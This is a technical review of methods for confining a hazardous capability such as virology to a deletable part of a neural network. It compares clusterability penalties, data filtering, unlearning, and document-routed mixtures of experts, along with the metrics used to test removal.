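# Unsupervised clusterability versus supervised routing for confining a hazardous capability to a removable part of a neural network

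## Removing a capability by deleting part of a network

A language model that can explain how vaccines work may also hold knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The two bodies of knowledge overlap, and ordinary training does nothing to separate them. A developer who wants to remove the hazardous virology but keep ordinary biology could train the network to confine the virology to an identifiable part, then delete that part. Researchers have tried this in two main ways. Some train the network to form weakly connected clusters of neurons, without specifying what each cluster should learn. Others use labelled examples to control which part of the network learns the hazardous material.

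The same technique would allow several versions of one model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a vetted biosecurity laboratory gets a version with advanced virology and everyone else gets a version without it, with the same general performance in both. AI companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers on users' requests, but both defences leave the knowledge in the model, where a clever prompt may still bring it out.

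The target capability is the one the developer has chosen to remove. Forget data are examples of what the model should lose, here papers on hazardous virology. Retain data are examples of what it should keep, including the rest of biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) treats both sets as ideals. In practice, a developer relies on a classifier to sort the documents, and it will miss some of the virology in documents that look harmless.

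### How deletion works

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the results, and passes on a simple function of the sum. The weights hold most of what the network has learned. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a loss function scores how bad the prediction was. The gradient gives, for every weight, how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. The training algorithm changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A passage about herpes viruses and a passage about cooking can both change the same weights, so there is no reason to expect the network to store virology in a separate part that could be deleted. Gradient routing, the main supervised method, blocks some of these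 changes depending on what the passage is about.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes each position through a wide layer of hidden neurons. A module can be any set of parameters that one can switch off together. In each block of a 254-million-parameter model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons for biology. Roland and colleagues added four small MLPs to every block alongside a large core MLP that always runs. The small MLPs were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

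Ablation means setting a module's parameters or outputs to zero. With four extra MLPs the arithmetic is plain, because the layer's output is a sum:

output = core(x) + m₁·aux₁(x) + m₂·aux₂(x) + m₃·aux₃(x) + m₄·aux₄(x)

Here x is the layer's input and each m is 1 or 0. Changing the virology module's m from 1 to 0 subtracts exactly what that module contributed at this layer and leaves the other terms unchanged. But later layers then receive a different input, and how well they still work depends on how much they relied on the missing term.

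If no modules were set aside in advance, one can look for them in the weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and edges join neurons in adjacent layers, with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. An algorithm then divides the nodes into clusters, normally twelve in their experiments, so that strong edges mostly stay inside clusters. They score a division by calculating the share of each cluster's edge weight that leads out of it and adding up these shares, so a low sum means a clean split. A simpler measure of the same idea is clusterability, the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters.

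Filan and colleagues found that training usually makes image classifiers split more cleanly into clusters than they did at random initialisation. This could help with removal, because deleting a cluster should disturb little outside it if few strong connections cross its boundary.

### Filtering the data, or editing the finished model

The surest way to keep virology out of a model is data filtering, which means training from scratch without the forget data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strictest filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a list of keywords extracted from documents on dual-use biology. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps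 of fine-tuning (further training) on texts about the missing subject.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a separation closer to the developer's problem. Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training data and tried to keep the model's knowledge of biology. They tested filtering single tokens as well as whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. They saw no noticeable decline on multiple-choice questions in biology and other subjects outside medicine.

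These results make the filtered model a good benchmark, since it shows how a network performs when it never learned the hazardous knowledge. But filtering is an imperfect safeguard, because a filter catches only what its classifier recognises. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models with deleted modules.

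The larger practical problem with filtering is that each combination of capabilities needs its own training run. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of a model, one trained only on general data and four that each added a single specialised domain. Producing all five took five full training runs with filtering, but only one with a network that had removable modules. A developer who wanted every combination of the four domains would need to train sixteen filtered models.

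Editing a finished model would take far less compute. Post-hoc unlearning does this with further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the usual method as fine-tuning on the data to be forgotten, often by gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights in the opposite direction from ordinary training. The model gets worse at the subject, but much of the knowledge often stays in the weights.

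*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a test of whether unlearning has removed information from a model. The tester splits the forget data in two, unlearns both parts, and then fine-tunes the model on one of them. If the model also recovers the other part, the information was probably never removed, provided the two parts hold unrelated facts. The paper cites recovery rates above 88 per cent, which Deeb and Roger reported in 2024 for the leading methods, and evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning.

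*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resists relearning better than several older methods, but not as well as a model retrained without the data. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and a rival both become less effective when an attacker fine-tunes on the forget data. Rathi and Radford's diagnosis is that models are not organised in a way that suits surgical extraction. If they are right, that organisation has to change during training.

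### Testing a claim of removal

Anyone who says that a capability is removable by deletion should be able to show four things.

1. The developer knows which module holds the capability. A tidy module somewhere in the network is no use to someone who cannot point to it.
2. Deleting the module brings performance on forget data down to that of a filtered model.
3. Performance on retain data survives the deletion. Wrecking the whole network would also get rid of the virology.
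4. Fine-tuning does not quickly restore what was lost. Any model can learn virology from enough virology papers, so "quickly" has to mean faster than a filtered model would learn it.

Comparing performance across subjects takes a common unit. Raw loss is a poor one, because it falls fast early in training and very slowly later, so that the same gap can stand for a little training or a great deal. Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio: the fraction of baseline training at which the baseline had reached the same loss. The baseline is an ordinary transformer trained on all the data. They record its loss on each domain about a hundred times during training and fit a curve to the readings:

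loss = A · (step + s₀)^(−α)

They fit the constants A, s₀ and α separately for each domain. They then use the curve to find the step at which the baseline reached the tested model's final loss, and divide it by the step the curve gives for the baseline's own final loss.

In a hypothetical example, a baseline model trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 3.0 on virology papers, having passed 3.2 at step 5,000. Another model, after deletion of its virology module, has a loss of 3.2 on the same papers. Its compute ratio on virology is 0.5 because it predicts virology as well as the baseline did halfway through training, even though its loss is only 7 per cent higher than the baseline's final loss.

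The ideal ratio on forget data is 0, but even filtering does not achieve it. Roland and colleagues ran one experiment on two million synthetic children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters standing in for the hazard. Filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics missing from their training data, probably because much of what helps to predict one story helps to predict another. Roland and colleagues' own model scored 0.77 after ablation, which is a success when judged against filtering. DEMix, an older design that gives each domain a separate subnetwork of equal size and has no shared core MLP, scored 0.26 on forget data and 0.25 on the general stories, so its low forget score shows that it had learned very little overall, not that it removed the capability better.

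The ratio can fall even as a model gets better at the removed domain, because it compares the model with a baseline of the same size, which also improves with size. Roland and colleagues report that larger models have lower ratios on removed domains but are still better at those domains in absolute terms. A developer worried about weapons should care mainly about the absolute level. The ratio is also based on how well the model predicts text, which is only a proxy for what someone could do with the model's help.

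### Whether a network divides, and where a capability lies

The clusters in a network's wiring may not match how a capability such as virology is distributed across its neurons. A network could split into twelve clean clusters with a little virology in each, or hold all its virology in one set of neurons with strong connections to everything else. Filan and colleagues define their graph from the learned weights, without using the data or the activity of the neurons, so it describes only the wiring.

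Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how far wiring determines function, in networks small enough to control fully. They built two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module its own handwritten digit. The task was for each module to recognise its digit, with roughly one further bit needed from its neighbour: whether the two digits were alike in being odd or even. The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were active. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

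Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when nothing connects the modules. Even with Q above 0.4, which means fewer than one in nine of the possible connections, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum. This was a set-up that favoured specialisation, with a separate input for each module and a task that came apart neatly.

Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated. This counts against the hope that virology will separate on its own from the biology around it. An experiment with fifty neurons sorting digits cannot settle what happens in a language model, but it shows that dividing a network cleanly does not guarantee specialised parts.

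Something has to put the virology knowledge in a particular module, and training signals differ in how much information about virology they contain. A penalty on connections between clusters contains the least, because it is computed from the weights alone, without labels. The network still learns from virology papers through its ordinary loss, but the penalty has the same value whether the virology knowledge ends up in the third cluster or in an identical seventh. A grouping signal contains more, because it marks some examples as belonging together without naming virology, as a document boundary does for two paragraphs of one virology paper. Labels for the target capability contain the most, and they let a developer choose the module in advance.

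Labelling data also takes more work than adding a penalty on the weights. O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 documents, some labelled by experts and some by a language model, to train the classifier for their less strict filter. Not all the training data needs labels, though. Shilov and colleagues sort theirs into forget, retain and unlabelled examples, and train on the unlabelled ones in the ordinary way. A developer who relies on a weight penalty still needs examples of virology to find out which cluster to delete.

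## The case for training separable clusters without labels

Labeling data takes work and foresight. A developer can label virology papers before training only if someone has already decided that virology is a hazard. Without labels, the developer can instead train the network so that its clusters barely interact, whatever each one turns out to do. When a hazard comes to light, the developer can run a few test examples through the network, find the cluster that handles them, and delete it with little damage to the others.

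If training without labels could isolate hazardous capabilities in separate clusters, developers would not have to list the hazards before training or sort a corpus into forget and retain data. They could also delete a virology cluster this year and a cybersecurity cluster next year from the same model without retraining it.

The papers behind the idea claim much less. Filan and colleagues wanted networks that engineers could divide into meaningful pieces and inspect. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had the same aim in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They mention selective removal only as a benefit of gradient routing, and they leave clusters that specialise in harmful tasks to future work. They also suggest that later researchers find a way to detect subtasks automatically, so that nobody has to specify them beforehand. The published objectives need no labels,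 but neither group tested extending them to deletion and reuse. The extended argument also depends on the hazardous knowledge collecting in one cluster.

### Penalising the cut, or starting with clusters

Finding the division of a network with the lowest normalised cut (the sum of outgoing shares described earlier) is computationally intractable in general, so Filan and colleagues penalise a differentiable substitute. They use the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A holds the absolute weights between neurons and D holds each neuron's total. If the network falls into k disconnected pieces, the k smallest eigenvalues of this matrix are zero, and a k-th eigenvalue close to zero means that the network can be split into k pieces by cutting little edge weight. They added the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues to the loss of a small network that learned to read handwritten digits. The cut over twelve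 clusters fell from 10.0 to 8.9, and accuracy held at about 96 per cent. That gain is doubtful because randomly shuffling the weights within each layer gave a still lower cut, 8.1 on average. The penalty had apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. The result was clearer in networks pruned of 90 per cent of their weights, where the cut fell from 7.1 to 5.5 and seven of the ten penalised networks had a lower cut than all fifty of their shuffled copies. But test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent.

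Their other method adds almost no computation, because it changes only the starting weights. It gives every hidden neuron one of c tags at random. It then multiplies each weight between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and each weight between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1), which keeps the average size of the weights the same. With ten tags and β at 0.6, weights between like-tagged neurons start 4.6 times as large as normal and the others 0.6 times. On handwritten digits, pruned networks that started this way ended with a cut of 5.8, against 8.9 for pruned networks with an ordinary start, and lost no accuracy. Divided by the twelve clusters, these cuts mean that about 48 per cent of a typical cluster's edge weight still led out of it, down from 74 per cent. Filan and colleagues report that neither method induced clusterability in convolutional networks,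 a design common in image recognition.

### A penalty on squared weights

Golechha and colleagues replaced the eigenvalues with a quantity that is cheap to compute at every training step. Take one weight matrix W, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight between neuron i on the input side and neuron j on the output side, and sort the neurons on both sides into k clusters. Clusterability is then

C = Σ Wᵢⱼ² · sᵢⱼ / Σ Wᵢⱼ²

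where sᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. C reaches 1 when no connection crosses a boundary. With k equal clusters and random weights it is about 1/k.

A layer with four inputs and four outputs is enough to show the calculation. Neurons 1 and 2 form one cluster, neurons 3 and 4 the other:

```
2  1 | 0  1
1  2 | 1  0
-----+-----
0  1 | 2  1
1  0 | 1  2
```

The squared weights sum to 24, and the two diagonal blocks account for 20 of that, so C is 20/24, or 0.83. Halving the four cross-cluster weights cuts the sum of their squares from 4 to 1, which raises C to 20/21, or 0.95.

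The same matrix shows how a higher C reduces the damage that deletion does to the other cluster. If every input is 1, the third output is 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Deleting inputs 1 and 2 lowers it to 3, a loss of 25 per cent in a cluster that the developer meant to keep. With the cross-cluster weights halved, the same deletion lowers it from 3.5 to 3, a loss of 14 per cent. The deletion leaves the other cluster exactly as it was only at C = 1. C is calculated from squared weights, so small weights count for little, and clusters with a C of 0.95 can depend on each other more than a reader would expect from that figure.

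The training objective combines C with the ordinary loss:

total loss = cross-entropy − λC

Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, and λ sets how much clusterability matters. Where several matrices have clusters, the objective includes a C for each. (The paper prints the sign differently in two places, but the minus fits its stated aim of maximising C.)

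Differentiating C gives the effect of the extra term on each weight. If T is the sum of all squared weights, the term pushes a cross-cluster weight w towards zero with a strength proportional to wC/T, and pushes a weight w inside a cluster away from zero with a strength proportional to w(1 − C)/T. In the example, the push on a cross-cluster weight of 1 is five times as strong as the push on an inside weight of 1. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves C unchanged, so shrinking all the weights equally does not reduce the penalty.

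Golechha and colleagues report results for λ = 40, which gives clusterability a large weight in the loss. At this value, raising clusterability C from 0.25 to 1 lowers the total loss by 30, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. They found their results stable across various values of λ, perhaps because clusterability dominates the objective at all of those values until C is close to 1.

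They used k = 4 for most experiments but call this choice arbitrary and recommend picking k to suit the task, possibly after trying several values. They also tried looking for existing clusters by grouping neurons with strong weights between them or weights whose gradients pointed the same way. Grouping by gradients gave a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they cut each layer into equal consecutive blocks and kept those blocks fixed. Before training, hidden neurons are interchangeable, and the weights can adapt to whatever boundaries the developer draws. Delaying the penalty until the network had partly trained also made no difference.

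Equal-sized clusters are less convenient for removal, because with k = 4, deleting one cluster takes out a quarter of the layer. Making them as small as the biology module of Shilov and colleagues would require k = 64. The objective also covers only one matrix at a time. Golechha and colleagues note that for a cluster to span several layers, the clusters on the output side of one matrix must match those on the input side of the next.

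### What the penalty achieved

Ordinary training leaves a network badly entangled by this measure. When Golechha and colleagues divided a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two clusters, they got a C of only 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. This is compatible with the finding by Filan and colleagues that training usually makes networks more clusterable, because the change in their unpruned digit networks was small. The cut was 10.2 to 10.4 at initialisation and about 10.0 after training, when some 84 per cent of a typical cluster's edge weight still crossed its boundary.

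With the penalty, the numbers change completely. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, for two passes over a subset of Wikipedia:

| Clusters (k) | C by chance | C before fine-tuning | C after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

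For four or more clusters, the original model was no more clusterable than chance, but a short fine-tuning run moved nearly all the squared weight inside the cluster boundaries. This is encouraging for adding clusters to an existing model, at least in terms of its connections.

The clearest success was on a toy problem, in which a one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It solved the task completely with every component fully clusterable, and it appeared to use the same algorithm that earlier researchers had found in ordinary networks. Results on harder tasks were more mixed. Gemma-1B, a language model of about a billion parameters, did worse on chemistry questions after fine-tuning with the clusterability penalty than without it.

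In theory, dividing a layer into clusters should reduce the number of concepts it can represent. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the layer's width. Four clusters, each a quarter of the layer's width, therefore have far fewer such directions in total than the undivided layer. Golechha and colleagues welcome this reduction because it narrows the search for interpretable features, but they concede that simpler networks are less expressive. A large language model may lack the spare capacity that lets a toy adder tolerate this loss.

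Their best evidence that the penalty reorganises computation comes from circuits, the parts of a network that a particular task needs. For each class of photograph in CIFAR-10, they removed connections one after another as long as the network could still recognise the class, then counted the parameters that remained. Circuits in the unclustered network had on average 61.25 per cent more parameters than those in the clustered one. The penalty applied to too few weights to explain this difference merely by setting them to zero. They count 1,024 cross-cluster connections in a network of 271,424 parameters. A layer of 64 by 64 neurons in four equal clusters would have 3,072, but that is still only about 1 per cent of the network's parameters.

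Smaller circuits would make removal easier, since there would be less to delete and less overlap with the rest of the network, but a circuit can be smaller when measured in weights and not when measured in nodes (single activations, such as the output of a hidden neuron). *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) pruned a transformer trained to classify images. Removing 70 per cent of its weights doubled a measure of how modular the remaining weights were, and left each class's circuit with about a third as many weights. But when Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own model's decisions equally well, those in the pruned models had slightly more nodes than those in the original. The weight counts had fallen only because pruning removed weights everywhere. That explanation does not fit the CIFAR-10 result, where the penalty affected so few connections. However, deleting a cluster switches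 off neurons, and Golechha and colleagues measured their circuits in parameters, so a circuit that is smaller by their measure need not have fewer neurons to delete.

### Other pressures that need no labels

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, repeated the test of the clusterability penalty on larger image sets. They write that the penalty damages accuracy, but they measured little loss. With four clusters in a layer of 512 neurons, accuracy on a hundred classes from the ImageNet photograph collection was 57.7 per cent with the penalty and 58.8 per cent without it. On CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, the clustered network scored slightly higher, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

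Rossigneux and Haroun propose making a layer modular through how it is used, without constraining its weights. They divide the layer into blocks of neurons and, for each image, keep the most active block and set the others to zero. They add two terms to the loss. One rewards having a single block that is clearly the most active for each image, and the other rewards even use of all the blocks over a batch, since otherwise the same block could be the most active every time. Neither term uses the image's class, although the classification loss does. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent, about the same as with the clusterability penalty, and the most active block carried about thirteen times as much information about the class. Similar classes, such as breeds of dog, tended to share a block. They tested this only on image classifiers with one to three modular layers, and name language models as a next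 step.

A different route lets the data decide how many clusters form. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. An ordinary penalty on squared weights, the common technique of weight decay, did not separate the four computations. The reason is geometric: the sum of squared weights stays the same when one remixes the signals in a hidden layer, so mixing costs nothing. Qian and colleagues instead multiply each squared outgoing weight by the activity of the neuron it comes from:

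penalty ∝ Σ W² · |h|^α

Here h is the neuron's activity, and α = 0 gives the ordinary penalty. The general form was derived from networks with noisy neurons. With α at 1 or 2, where the noise grows with a neuron's activity, the networks formed four clusters, one for each function, although the number of clusters was not set in advance.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what advocates of label-free training hope for, a network that finds the real divisions in its task. But this task had exact divisions, with a separate input for each part, whereas virology has no clean border with the rest of biology. The training data needed also grew exponentially with the number of parts, which is discouraging for a model that learns thousands of subjects.

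### Finding the cluster after training

Once a network has well-separated clusters, Golechha and colleagues use two interventions to find out what each one does. The OFF intervention ablates a single cluster. If the network then fails at a task, that cluster was necessary for it. The ON intervention ablates every cluster except one. If the network still succeeds, the remaining cluster was sufficient. In their CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, although the unclustered network also had groups of neurons that specialised in particular classes.

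To find the virology cluster, the developer would need a set of virology questions and a set of questions on subjects to keep. A hypothetical model with four clusters answers 70 per cent of each set correctly. Switching off cluster 1, 2 or 4 barely changes either score. Switching off cluster 3 lowers the virology score to 30 per cent and the other score to 68, so the developer would delete cluster 3. The search takes one run of the questions for each cluster, and a few hundred questions might be enough, far fewer than the labelled documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to train a filter. Labelling clusters after training is practical because the developer labels a handful of modules instead of the corpus.

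The OFF intervention tests removal more directly because it is the deletion itself. The ON intervention can reveal a second copy of the knowledge. If clusters 2 and 3 could each answer virology questions alone, switching off either would change little, and a developer who relied on the OFF test would conclude that the knowledge was not concentrated in any cluster. However, a cluster can also fail the ON test because it lacks general language ability that the other clusters supply. In a clustered version of GPT-2, an older language model, Golechha and colleagues found that no single cluster could produce the right prediction alone for about 80 per cent of test items. A developer may therefore have to switch off clusters in combination. There are only six pairs to test with four clusters, but 2,016 with 64.

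Both interventions also assume that a capability corresponds to a group of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found networks where it does not. They trained a recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step) on several cognitive tasks, then tried to disable either of two unrelated tasks without harming the other. Deleting individual neurons gave a separation score of zero. They then used labelled examples of the two tasks to learn a rotation of the network's activity, deleted some of the rotated coordinates and rotated back, which raised the score to 0.37. A more general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. The network had kept the two tasks partly separate in combinations of neurons, without any clusterability penalty. In language models, they used pairs of sentences to separate grammar from meaning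 in a similar way. They checked that result by seeing which sentences each part grouped together, but did not test whether deleting a part removed an ability.

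## The case for grouping the training data without naming the hazard

Some researchers take a position between penalizing the weights and labeling the hazard. They think a network needs a grouping signal to form useful modules, but that nobody has to list domains, let alone hazards, before training. Document boundaries, for example, already come with the training data and can provide this signal.

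One alternative is to sort the corpus into domains such as mathematics and biology and give each domain its own part of the network, as DEMix and the newer FlexOlmo and BTX do. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) argue in *EMO* that domain labels for a whole training corpus are ambiguous and hard to obtain, and that they build human biases into the model. Fixed domains also make it hard to apply the model to a domain that nobody planned for. This inflexibility may be the worst problem for removal, because a developer who trained with a single biology domain can delete only all of biology or none of it, and a hazard that falls between two domains has no module of its own.

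Researchers have tried replacing domain labels with document boundaries, automatic clusters of documents with similar meanings, or the identity of each source.

### Why ordinary experts follow surface patterns

EMO is a mixture of experts. In this common design, each block has many small MLPs (the experts) in place of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router is a small layer that turns the token's internal state x into a probability for every expert:

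p = softmax(r(x))

Here r(x) is a list of scores, one per expert, and softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The block runs the k experts with the highest probabilities and sums their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

The router in a mixture-of-experts model usually doesn't send all the text on one subject, such as virology, to the same few experts. If it did, a developer could delete those experts and keep the rest. Wang and colleagues ran the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents through a standard mixture of experts and grouped the tokens by their routing probabilities. The tokens of any one document were scattered over many groups. The groups corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so the word "of" in a virology paper goes to much the same experts as the word "of" in a recipe.

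Part of the explanation is that the router handles each token separately, and nothing in the loss rewards it for treating two tokens from the same document alike. The other part is load balancing. Designers want the router to use all the experts, so they add a penalty to the loss:

penalty ∝ n · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave it. With four experts, the sum is 1 if they are used equally and 4 if every token goes to one expert with certainty. The usual software computes this over a small batch of only a few documents. Using the experts evenly within such a batch means spreading each document's tokens across many of them, which is the opposite of what a removable module requires.

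*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well one can detect a concept from a single neuron's activity. Inside experts, one neuron often did nearly as well as any larger group, while in ordinary dense models (those without experts) a single neuron did much worse. So a mixture of experts may have quite specialised neurons even where whole experts follow surface patterns. This helps anyone trying to interpret the model, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to delete virology by switching off a few experts, because the relevant neurons could be spread over many of them.

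### One pool of experts for each document

EMO keeps the architecture of a standard mixture of experts but changes how the router works during training. For each document, training proceeds as follows.

1. The router computes its probabilities for every token, as usual.
2. It averages these probabilities over the whole document. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
3. For each token, it sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
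4. Each token uses the k most probable experts in the pool.

Take a hypothetical document of three tokens in a layer of four experts, with a pool of two and one active expert per token:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| virus | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| capsid | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| of | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

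Experts 1 and 3 have the highest averages and form the pool. In a standard model, "of" would go to expert 4, perhaps along with the prepositions from every other document. In EMO, the token's probabilities for experts 1 and 3 become 0.33 and 0.67, so it goes to expert 3. Expert 3 learns from this "of" as part of a text about viruses, and none of the document's tokens change expert 4.

The usual load-balancing penalty, computed over a few documents at a time, would discourage a document from keeping to its pool of experts. Wang and colleagues compute the penalty over all the documents that their machines are processing in parallel, which encourages different documents to use different experts but lets each document keep to its pool. Training was noticeably less stable with the usual method.

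The size of the pool also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained the model with a fixed pool of 32 experts, it worked well with 32 experts and worse at other sizes, including the full set. In a short training run, this version scored 36.6 per cent with 32 experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but only 33.6 per cent with all 128. They now draw the pool size at random for each document, from the number of active experts up to the full set, which raised the two scores to 37.0 and 38.1 per cent. A developer who deletes a small virology module keeps most of the experts, so the model would have to work at those sizes.

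The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that always runs. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase, and trained a standard mixture of experts on the same data for comparison. They divided two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, into subject areas such as physics and law. For each area, they ranked the experts by their average routing probability on sample questions, kept the highest-ranked and removed the rest.

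With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy, while the standard model lost 10. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model lost 15. A single sample question was enough to pick good experts for EMO if it came with a few worked examples. If the same were true of hazardous subjects, finding a module after training would take very few labels.

Wang and colleagues also took the finished standard model and applied the document pools only in the final phase of training. On MMLU, the scores were as follows:

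| Experts kept | EMO from the start | Document pools in the final phase only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The late start gave the model some of the same structure, but it lost more accuracy as the number of experts fell.

These scores look less impressive given that guessing yields about 25 per cent on MMLU, only 17.8 points below the full EMO model. But with 16 experts, EMO still scores 14.9 points above guessing, or 84 per cent of the original margin, whereas a standard model that drops 15 points from a similar score is close to guessing. The full modular model also scored slightly lower than the standard one on four of Wang and colleagues' five groups of tests, by up to 1.9 points, although they describe it as matching the standard model.

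Wang and colleagues' attempt to reproduce an older design, ModuleFormer, comes closest to a direct comparison of training with and without grouping. ModuleFormer's training objective strengthens the statistical link between tokens and experts without using document boundaries. In their reproduction, it did no better than a standard mixture of experts, and it degraded badly with fewer than 40 per cent of the experts. This is weak evidence because it comes from a rival team, though Wang and colleagues say that the result agrees with ModuleFormer's published figures.

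The experts in EMO seem to follow subject matter. When Wang and colleagues repeated the grouping of tokens, an AI tool described the new groups with phrases such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". This structure was weaker in the early layers. The groups are also far broader than the developer's target. Virology would probably share experts with the rest of medicine, which the developer wants to keep.

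### Keeping a useful subset and deleting a harmful one

Nobody has yet shown that one can delete a domain from EMO. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off experts for gambling or adult content in a product for children, and could expose biomedical knowledge only under certain conditions. They offer this as a possible alternative to filtering the data, but list it among their future directions. None of their experiments removes a domain's experts and then tests the remaining model on that domain.

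Their experiments correspond to the ON intervention of Golechha and colleagues, which keeps a single part and tests whether it is enough. Removal depends on the OFF intervention, which deletes that part and keeps the rest. Even if 32 experts make an excellent small biology model, the other 96 may have learned overlapping material, in which case deleting the 32 would remove very little biology.

EMO's training makes this overlap plausible. The pool size is equally likely to be anything from 8 to 127, so the average pool has about 67 experts, more than half the layer. When the pool is near its maximum, the tokens of a virology paper can go to almost any expert, as in a standard model. The expert that always runs and the attention heads also learn from every document. Deleting the experts that the router selects most often for virology would leave all of these in place.

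A few of the results are more encouraging. On questions that fit no subject area, small subsets of EMO did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that abilities are localised. The performance of randomly chosen subsets also fell quickly towards chance as they became smaller. But as with any ON test, a subset may fail only because it lacks general language ability.

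Park and colleagues (2024) built an earlier design, Monet, as a mixture of experts in which each expert was meant to represent a single concept. After training, they identified the experts tied to a domain and removed them. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) count Monet among the work that gives some evidence of localisation in mixtures of experts, but only for coarse attributes such as a text's language or general topic. Wang and colleagues add that such designs do not ensure that a subset of the experts can work without the rest.

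Deletion also has to apply to the experts themselves. *GRIP* (2026) finds that ordinary unlearning methods, when used on mixtures of experts, tend to change the router so that it stops sending questions to the experts that hold the knowledge, leaving the knowledge in place. Blocking certain experts only in the router has the same problem if anyone else obtains the weights, because they can undo the block and restore the experts.

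### Clustering documents by meaning

A document boundary links the paragraphs of one virology paper to each other, but not to those of the next virology paper. In EMO, the two papers share experts only if the router happens to treat them alike. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) makes that link explicit by using an algorithm to sort the training data into clusters of similar meaning, without any labels, before the model learns from it. The developer also splits the model's parameters into separate blocks, and a small router learns which block should receive the main update from each cluster.

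The model uses all its parameters to process a text, but gradient masking confines most of the update to the block that the router has picked. If the virology papers end up in one cluster, one block should learn most of their content. To remove a text later, the developer freezes the router, finds the block for the text's cluster, and applies an existing unlearning method to that block alone.

In two standard tests of unlearning, models kept more of their general usefulness after unlearning with this method than with the baseline methods. The tests were TOFU, which uses facts about invented authors, and MUSE, which scores unlearning in six ways. Forgetting and the remaining privacy risk for the forgotten data were about the same as with the baselines.

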